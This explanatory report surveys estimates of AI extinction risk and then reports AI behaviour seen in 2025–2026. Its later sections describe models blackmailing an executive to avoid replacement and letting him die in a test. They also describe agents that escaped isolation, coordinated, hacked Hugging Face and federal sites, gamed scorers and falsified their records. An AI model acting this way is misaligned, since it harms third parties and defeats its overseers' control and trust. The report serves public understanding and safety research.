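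They disagreed mainly about how soon AI would far exceed people at everything, how often it would develop lethal goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. These disagreements rested on a disagreement about method. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. The worried group started from the many large animals that died out after humans arrived. Many sceptics found even their own figures worryingly high.

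One commenter on the project thought that an argument can't be good enough if it fails to persuade people with a good record of prediction. He added that worried specialists also have a reason to fool themselves, because if they are right they are among the most important people in history. Another replied, in effect, that the worried side needs theory because it is predicting a break with the past, whereas a sceptic can say that nothing like this has ever happened. The first commenter is right that the superforecasters' judgement counts for something, but they earned their reputation on questions about the next few months or years of world politics, and nobody has a record of predicting extinctions.

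The participants also looked for questions whose answers, before 2030, could change their minds. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would report an AI that could copy itself and avoid shutdown. But they expected the answer to one of their best questions to close only 1.2 percentage points of a 22.7-point gap. The sceptics said that real demonstrations would change their views more than theory would.

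Some of the forecasts can now be checked against events. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. On four tests of AI progress, experts had given an average probability of 24.6 per cent to the results that AI systems achieved, and superforecasters had given 9.7 per cent. Superforecasters had put the chance of an AI reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 at 2.3 per cent, and experts had put it at 8.6 per cent.

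Both groups therefore underestimated the pace of AI progress, and the people less worried about extinction underestimated it more. This counts a little against the sceptics, who were less worried partly because they expected a transition lasting centuries. But across all 38 questions, which included climate technology and nuclear weapons, the two groups were about equally accurate, and neither did better than simply assuming that current trends would continue. The institute found no correlation between a person's accuracy and their estimate of long-term risk.

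### The public, and what the wording does

The public has less expertise than any of these groups but seems more worried. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) reports that 53 per cent of the 1,770 American adults in an October 2025 YouGov poll for Yahoo News thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would destroy humanity.

That share looks similar to the 51 per cent of AI researchers who put the chance of extinction or a permanent loss of power at 10 per cent or more, but the two groups agreed to very different statements. A researcher who puts the chance at 10 per cent would probably tell YouGov that the disaster is unlikely. "Somewhat likely" also has no fixed meaning, and one person may use it for a 20 per cent chance and another for 60 per cent.

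Answers to other questions are even less informative about the odds of disaster. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) describes an October 2026 poll for the Associated Press in which about eight in ten Americans thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. People may want that control even if they think a disaster is unlikely. In the same poll, 64 per cent thought AI was developing too fast, but a truck driver from Minnesota said his main worry was losing his job. *Will AI harm humans?* (CBS News, 2026) reports that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it.

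Survey results vary with the question asked. In November 2026 Russian Field asked 1,800 Russian adults whether fears of AI escaping human control were justified or exaggerated. Fifty-nine per cent called them justified and 31 per cent exaggerated, according to Komsomolskaya Pravda's *Большинство россиян назвали реальной угрозу потери контроля над ИИ* (2026). Questions about AI products get more positive answers. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that 59 per cent of people worldwide saw more benefits than drawbacks in such products in 2025, up from 55 per cent a year earlier.

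Surveys of experts have the same problem. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts judged that 18 of 24 risks each had more than a 10 per cent chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years. A catastrophe here could mean a loss of $100 billion or a million deaths, and human extinction would kill about 8,000 times as many people. The result is therefore not directly comparable with the AI Impacts result, although it sounds far more alarming.

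Even a seemingly harmless change in the wording of a question can affect the answers. Researchers in the latest AI Impacts survey gave machines an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When the question was about automating every occupation, the date was 2098, although a machine that can do every task could presumably do every job.

CSET's *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk* uses a die to show why "will it?" and "could it?" are different questions. Suppose you know that one side has a star and two sides don't, but you can't see the other three. If someone asks how confident you are of rolling a star, you might say one in six, because you know of only one. If they ask whether a star could come up, you might say four in six. Both answers are reasonable, and the gap between them, which is very wide for AI, measures what you don't know.

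Details also get lost when people report the results. In TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026), Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute described the AI Impacts median as something like a 10 per cent chance that AI "kills us all". The question also covered futures in which people survive but permanently lose power, and the median doesn't show how much of the 10 per cent belongs to each outcome. The FRI asked panelists what share of their colleagues would say in 2030 that AI had progressed rapidly. The average answer was 23 per cent, which the FRI's report first presented as the probability of rapid progress. The FRI corrected the wording after readers, including the physicist titotal, objected, according to the comments on Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*.

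### Who answers

Only about a tenth of the researchers whom AI Impacts and Field contacted replied. If those who ignored AI Impacts were half as likely as those who answered to give a chance of at least 10 per cent, the share among all the researchers it contacted would be about 28 per cent, not 51. Most groups of researchers responded to the 2023 survey at similar rates, which is reassuring, but worried people within each group could still have been more likely to respond. The bias could also run the other way. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that surveys may include too many researchers who are optimistic about their field's potential.

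Self-selection can strongly affect survey results, because few people attend an event about a danger they think is imaginary. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey at Harvard University in which attendees gave a median answer between 40 and 60 per cent. AI researchers had answered 5 per cent to nearly the same question in 2023.

People who make a career of the subject, like the eight DeepMind researchers who rated Yudkowsky's list, have chosen it much more deliberately. They may have taken it up because they were already worried, so their worry can't show that studying the subject makes people worry. They don't all think alike, however. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), based on interviews with 17 safety experts, found more opposition than expected to the standard view that the main threat is an AI taking over.

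The people building the most powerful systems are the hardest to survey. AI Impacts finds its respondents through published papers, and the leading companies publish less than they used to. Palisade Research, a non-profit that warns about AI, filmed 22 interviews and has published 12, all with current or former employees of these companies. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that Geoffrey Irving put the chance of human extinction at about 50 per cent and Neel Nanda at 10 per cent or more. Palisade admits it found interviewees through its own contacts and that safety researchers are overrepresented.

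Medians also leave out anyone who won't give a number. When the newspaper *Svenska Dagbladet* asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts about the risk of extinction or a comparable loss of control by 2050, some thought it was low and others said nobody knew enough to estimate it. According to Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*, the highest estimates, between 60 and 80 per cent, came from three professors of mathematics.

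### Hinton and Bengio change their minds

Following the same people over time avoids some of these problems, because their expertise stays much the same while their opinions change. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio had worked on neural networks for decades before they became publicly alarmed in 2023.

In May 2023, just after leaving Google, Hinton told the *New York Times* that he, like most people, had believed machines cleverer than humans were a long way off: "I thought it was 30 to 50 years or even longer away." He had also regarded artificial neural networks as poor imitations of the brain. By 2023 he suspected that they had the better way of learning, partly because many copies of a model can share whatever each of them learns. His earlier doubt was therefore mostly about the first step of the argument, that people will build a machine able to outplan them. In September 2026, he told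 the BBC that a 10 per cent chance of AI killing everyone within a decade didn't seem unreasonable, but that "nobody knows how to estimate it", according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026).

Bengio knew the argument before it alarmed him, because he had explained Russell's concern to LeCun on Facebook in 2019. But he too had thought there was plenty of time. "We thought AI would happen in decades or centuries," he said in a later talk, "but it might be just in a few years." He wrote on his blog in August 2023 that another obstacle was having to question the value of his own work. He found it painful to think that he might have contributed to something destructive, and he wrote that people naturally brush such thoughts aside. Yudkowsky gave a similar explanation for his own six-year delay.

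Bengio suggested that people, starting with himself, ask about a sequence of better-defined events that could lead to a catastrophe instead of trying to predict the catastrophe directly. This makes it harder to reject the whole argument just because its conclusion is unpleasant, and it shows which step a person doubts.

Both accounts suggest that experts can understand the danger for years without worrying much, until they see machines that make it seem close. But these are only two cases, and a famous scientist who becomes alarmed attracts more attention than one who stays calm. LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, with Hinton and Bengio for their work on neural networks. He saw the same machines improve and still thinks people exaggerate the risk of an AI takeover. TVW quotes his view that the biggest danger is centralised control of AI, because AI will filter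 all the information people receive.

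## Tests and incidents of 2025 and 2026

Hinton and Bengio became alarmed after seeing what machines could do, without hearing any new argument. Other people may also be able to look for the danger instead of reasoning about it in advance. Researchers can give an AI an opportunity to do harm and count how often it does so, and companies can discover harmful behavior by accident.

### The blackmail experiment

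In June 2025 Anthropic published "Agentic Misalignment", an experiment on 16 language models. Researchers put a model in charge of an email account at a fictional company, where the emails showed that an executive was having an affair and was about to replace the model with another AI. The programmer Simon Willison notes in a piece also titled *Agentic Misalignment* that Anthropic had already tried a similar scenario on its own Claude Opus 4, which often threatened to reveal the affair if the replacement went ahead.

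Anthropic reported that in one version, Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash used blackmail in 96 per cent of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80 per cent, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79 per cent. In a more extreme version, the executive was trapped in a server room without enough oxygen, and the model could cancel the automatic call for help. Most of the models cancelled it in at least some runs, leaving him to die.

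The test scenario turns Stuart Russell's coffee robot example into a story, with an email in place of the off switch. TechTalks' *Anthropic research shows the insider threat of agentic misalignment* (2025) presented the results as a warning to developers who give language models tools for taking actions.

The obvious objection is that Anthropic's researchers arranged the emails so that blackmail was almost the only way for the model to prevent its replacement. They also called the server-room scene extremely contrived. Language models learn from a vast number of stories, and a secret affair mentioned in a story usually matters to the plot. A model may therefore write the blackmail email because that is how such a story usually continues.

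One of Anthropic's results counts against this explanation. Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail 55 per cent of the time when it wrote that the situation seemed real, compared with 6.5 per cent when it wrote that it was probably in a test. We would expect the opposite if it had been playing along with an obvious fiction. But the researchers sorted these runs by what the model happened to write, so the comparison can't show that believing the situation was real caused the blackmail.

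Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, made a broader criticism in *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025). They compared research on scheming AI with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs and signed "water bird" on seeing a swan. Researchers noted down such feats without asking how often they would happen by chance. Another chimpanzee, Nim, produced a 16-sign "sentence" that consisted of repeated demands for an orange. The psychologist Herb Terrace recorded every session with Nim and found that the trainers had been prompting the signs without realising it.

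Summerfield and colleagues found similar weaknesses in the AI studies, including reliance on anecdotes, a lack of control conditions and descriptions of models as if they had human motives. In one study, researchers told a model to achieve its goal "at all costs", then called it scheming when the model disabled a safeguard to do so. The critics thought the danger was serious enough to deserve better evidence.

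By this standard, the blackmail study is better than the work with Washoe, because Anthropic counted every run and included a control. In the control, where the model faced neither replacement nor a conflict over goals, the blackmail almost disappeared. But the blackmail rates come from a few invented stories, and nobody knows how often similar situations arise in real offices.

Newer models did better in tests like these. In September 2025 Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 hardly ever misbehaved in them. But the model often recognised that it was being tested, so it may behave well generally or only when it detects a test.

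### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, an OpenAI test led to a real attack that nobody had scripted. OpenAI was using a set of tasks called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could break into software. It launched tens of thousands of agents, each of which was supposed to work alone and without internet access. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 then took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The attack killed nobody, but the agents gained control of parts of the company's live systems and downloaded four private collections of code.

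The number of agents comes from Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, and Ryan Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. OpenAI published its own technical report on the same day, 26 August. It contains an embarrassing series of dates:

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
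|---|---|
| May | Agents in training begin to leave one another messages. A team at OpenAI sees an agent doing this and reaching the internet without permission. |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert. Staff trace it to an ExploitGym test and advise that the test can continue. |
| 4–5 July | A service that the agents share breaks down. Staff discover that agents have taken control of it, and they shut it down. |
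| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its hacking tests. |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that it has had a break-in. |
| 17 July | OpenAI, a customer of Hugging Face, asks whether the break-in has affected OpenAI's data. |
| 19–20 July | After another alert, OpenAI stops the test and finds that its own agents were probably responsible. |

OpenAI noticed the attack about a week after it had ended. Norbert Wiener warned in 1960 about operators who have a working off switch but don't know when to press it. OpenAI could have stopped the agents at any time, and its staff had looked into their behaviour twice in the two weeks before the attack. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several warning signs.

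### What the agents were trying to do

At first the break-in looked like a theft of test answers. In July, Fortune (2026) described the agents as searching Hugging Face's data for solutions to pass the test. A Hugging Face employee who had studied the attack said that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved somewhat cautiously.

Each ExploitGym task asks an agent to break into a program through a particular flaw and bring back a piece of data, called a flag, as proof. Some tasks were impossible by mistake because the flaw couldn't be used to break in. Wijk and colleagues found that agents given these tasks began looking for ways to cheat, and within about four hours they had worked out how to produce the flag for any task.

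The agents could then have submitted the flags and passed. But they had read the published paper on ExploitGym, which led them to expect that the scorer would also check how they got each flag. As far as the investigators know, OpenAI's version made no such check. The agents spent several days trying to defeat the check they expected, and most of those that attacked Hugging Face were looking for information about how the scorer worked.

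One agent assigned work to hundreds of others. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to learn something useful to the others. In about 7 per cent of the transcripts the investigators examined, agents falsified the record of what they were doing, though only in small trials that were easy to notice. A few agents held back, including one that wrote that the attack was "malicious activity" and that it should not take part.

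OpenAI traced much of this to a fairly ordinary cause, the way it had trained the models. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It found a way to copy the original and received a reward, which made similar cheating more likely. Such cheating became more common over the training runs that led to the incident. OpenAI had also trained the main model while agents were already using an unauthorised message board.

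OpenAI wanted the agents to solve problems but rewarded whatever the scorer accepted, the same flaw as in Bill Hibbard's 2001 design. The July runs were tests, which measure a model without training it, so the agents got no reward for passing. They were repeating habits that earlier rewards had formed. That fits Alex Turner's later view that reward shapes what a network does without necessarily becoming its goal.

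The warning from Summerfield and colleagues applies here too. A network trained on human writing would probably produce messages like the agents', one of which begins "OH MY GOD!", whatever was going on inside it. Words that come easily to readers of these messages, such as "sacrifice" and "excitement", may therefore not describe the agents' internal states. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 very long transcripts, so they relied on AI systems for much of the reading. According to a commenter on the report's LessWrong page, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, they mostly used GPT-5.6 Sol. That model had itself done about 5 per cent of the hacking, according to an estimate in Greenblatt's (2026) summary of the report.

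Other commenters complained that OpenAI had limited the investigation to a short period and a list of seven questions, and could remove passages from the report. The investigators also had no access to the model that did most of the hacking. They had written in the report that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where noted. They had also written that OpenAI had twice invited them back after their first visit, partly to see more data. The counts of agents and messages seem reliable because the messages survive, but the account of the agents' motives is less certain.

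### Which parts of the argument it supports

The break-in is strong evidence for one of the four steps in the basic argument, that an AI can pursue a goal its makers didn't intend. Competent engineers gave the agents a task, and hundreds of them pursued a passing mark in ways OpenAI never wanted.

The agents' behavior partly supports the claim that a wrong goal sets a machine against people. They collected passwords, took over accounts and recruited one another without being told to. These steps are useful for almost any task, and the thesis of instrumental convergence predicts that agents with many different goals will take such steps. However, the agents were trying to fool a scoring program, not to hurt anyone, and Greenblatt writes that they "only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans".

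The agents in the break-in were formidable hackers, but they misjudged the test and did days of unnecessary work as a result, so the break-in doesn't show that AI can outplan people in most fields. It also isn't evidence that an AI could kill its makers, because the agents controlled no weapons or machinery, and OpenAI shut them down once it understood what was happening.

The escape bears on the old dispute between Eric Drexler, who thought people could confine a dangerous machine, and Vernor Vinge, who thought the machine would get out. These agents escaped although they were far from superintelligent. But the confinement was not a serious attempt to hold a determined adversary. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure what the models could do. It later found that the instructions and software it uses in ChatGPT could make an agent more than 100 times less likely to break into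 other systems during the test.

That is a large improvement, but the number of agents also matters. If each of 30,000 agents independently has a one-in-10,000 chance of setting up a message board that others can join, the chance that at least one does so is 95 per cent. Making each agent 100 times less likely to do so lowers the chance to 3 per cent. If the company later runs 100 times as many agents, the chance returns to 95 per cent.

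### A warning or an ordinary failure

*The Hugging Face attack surprised me* gives Cotra's personal opinion of the attack, which she helped investigate. She had expected to find a few agents that had escaped separately and were stealing answers, but she was wrong about the scale, the messages, the motive, the cooperation and the falsified records. Cotra has studied the danger for years, and Karnofsky had used her forecast to estimate how many AIs might one day act together. Even specialists failed to see the danger, if seeing it means predicting how an accident will unfold.

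The person who chose the report for LessWrong's front page wrote that people had long expected AI to pursue arbitrary goals ruthlessly, but that he had not foreseen details such as agents recruiting other agents that had nearly used up their budgets.

Cotra wrote that, compared with the cheating known six months earlier, the incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". She thought agents would probably be able to keep hidden copies of themselves running inside an AI company within another six months. The copies might then recruit newer models and weaken the company's monitoring. The copies could come to control the company as it handed over more of its work, and governments might by then depend on the company's systems.

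Her percentage describes how far AI has progressed toward the outcome in her scenario, not how likely that outcome is, and it depends on how one measures progress. The agents in July cooperated on a large scale and tampered with records, which are both parts of her scenario, but they made little effort to hide from people. The incident did not test whether they could stay hidden for months, win over a newer model or seize physical power.

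Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, had taken a calmer view of such failures in their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They compare AI to electricity and the internet, and expect its effects to be large but to take decades, because organisations change slowly and don't trust important work to machines that have failed at less important work. They also distinguish what an AI can do from the power people let it have. People can limit that power with monitoring, restricted access and backup systems, even if nobody knows how to give an AI exactly the right goals.

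Much of what happened in July fits this view. OpenAI let agents share a service that didn't keep them apart, and its staff let a test continue after an alert. The company's security lessons include giving each program as little access as possible and not relying on any single barrier, both standard advice for protecting computers from human attackers. One commenter on Cotra's essay asked why OpenAI hadn't simply run the tests on machines with no internet connection. OpenAI adopted a similar measure in the autumn, when it took its models offline before training them again.

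The break-in is another problem for Narayanan and Kapoor because their argument relies on people withholding power from an AI until it has earned their trust, and these agents took power that nobody had offered them. They did this inside the company that made them, using a model that OpenAI never intended to release. The slow spread of a technology through the economy offers no protection before the technology is released.

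### Yudkowsky's fire alarm

Yudkowsky had predicted that people would disagree about evidence of this sort. His October 2017 essay, *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, begins with a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley asked students to complete a questionnaire in a room that slowly filled with smoke. Students who were alone reported the smoke 75 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent for those sitting with two actors who pretended not to care.

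Five of the eight groups of three real students did nothing. If each student had been as likely to act as one sitting alone, all three would have done nothing in only about one group in 64. Yudkowsky's explanation is that people don't want to look foolish, so they stay calm while they check how others are reacting, and everyone sees a room full of calm people.

A fire alarm solves this problem even though it is usually false. When it sounds, everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody has to feel embarrassed about leaving. Yudkowsky argued that nothing would do this for general AI, because "the smoke under the door is always going to be arguable". When a computer beat the world chess champion, people concluded that chess was easier than they had thought. Experts would also judge how far off general AI was by how hard their own work felt, which can mislead even the people closest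 to success. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later.

MIRI's *October 2017 Newsletter* (2017) quotes his view that people who wait for a clear signal will, in the average case, "not act at all until after it's essentially over".

Some readers thought an alarm was possible. One suggested that a disaster such as an AI attack on a nuclear power station would change public opinion at once. Another pointed out that people obey fire alarms partly because they practiced fire drills at school, and proposed agreeing beforehand on how to respond to a future advance in AI.

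Yudkowsky's reasoning about signs that general AI is near also applies to the break-in, though the break-in was mainly a sign that existing AI can get out of control. Cotra and someone persuaded by Narayanan and Kapoor could agree on every fact in the two reports and still disagree about whether to be alarmed.

### Who slowed down

People nevertheless reacted more strongly than one would expect from the essay. OpenAI stopped all work on the model responsible on 25 July. On 18 August, Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company had paused training of its most advanced models and moved resources to safety. In September, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for "extreme caution". Six days later Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier". He proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating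 the pace of development across the industry, and seeking international cooperation. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, agreed that the pace needed to be controlled.

OpenAI paused training again on 25 September. A few hours earlier, according to Condon's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026), it had disclosed that its agents had gone beyond their instructions while searching federal websites. In one case, they found public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere on the internet. In another, they found keys for developers at the Department of Education, but collected only public information. The company expected to have to "hit pause" again. Training resumed about six days later, on 1 October, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*.

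Anthropic's delay was longer and did not follow an accident. On 30 November Amodei announced that the company would postpone the first stage of training its next flagship model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, because it wanted stronger safeguards. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) notes that smaller research projects continued and would recover some of the lost time. Eleven days before the announcement, Anthropic had raised $81.3 billion in its first public sale of shares. Because the delay costs Anthropic money, it is better evidence of concern than the company's support for rules that slow everyone down. That support is weak evidence, since such rules could help a company that is already ahead.

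These statements count against part of Yudkowsky's explanation. By the end of 2026 the heads of two leading companies had said publicly that AI was advancing too fast, and neither seemed afraid of looking foolish. But there was still no general agreement that it was time to act. Although President Donald Trump agreed with China's president, Xi Jinping, to share information about the dangers of AI, he said the United States would not be "putting on brakes". The reason he gave, as quoted by Condon, was that "they want to stop our progress because we're leading China by a lot".

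The companies faced a different problem from the students in the smoky room, who risked embarrassment if they left early. A company that stops early may lose to a rival that carries on, as Shane Legg had pointed out to Yudkowsky in 2008. A fire alarm doesn't solve this problem, because everyone can hear it and still wait for someone else to go first.

Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026) describes a November 2026 proposal by Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, for all developers to stay below a shared limit on capability until they can monitor their models better. One of his measures of capability is how well a model predicts the next piece of text in a fixed sample. However, each company uses different data, and later training can make a model more capable without changing that score. No other company had agreed to the limit when he proposed it.

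Amodei asked for a federal law instead. It would require companies to assess the risks before each new round of training and to let outside experts test their models. A regulator could block the release of a dangerous model. He argued that voluntary promises were not enough and that "the only way to ensure widespread compliance is to enshrine it in law". Such a law would normally need the signature of Trump, who thinks fears about AI are overblown.
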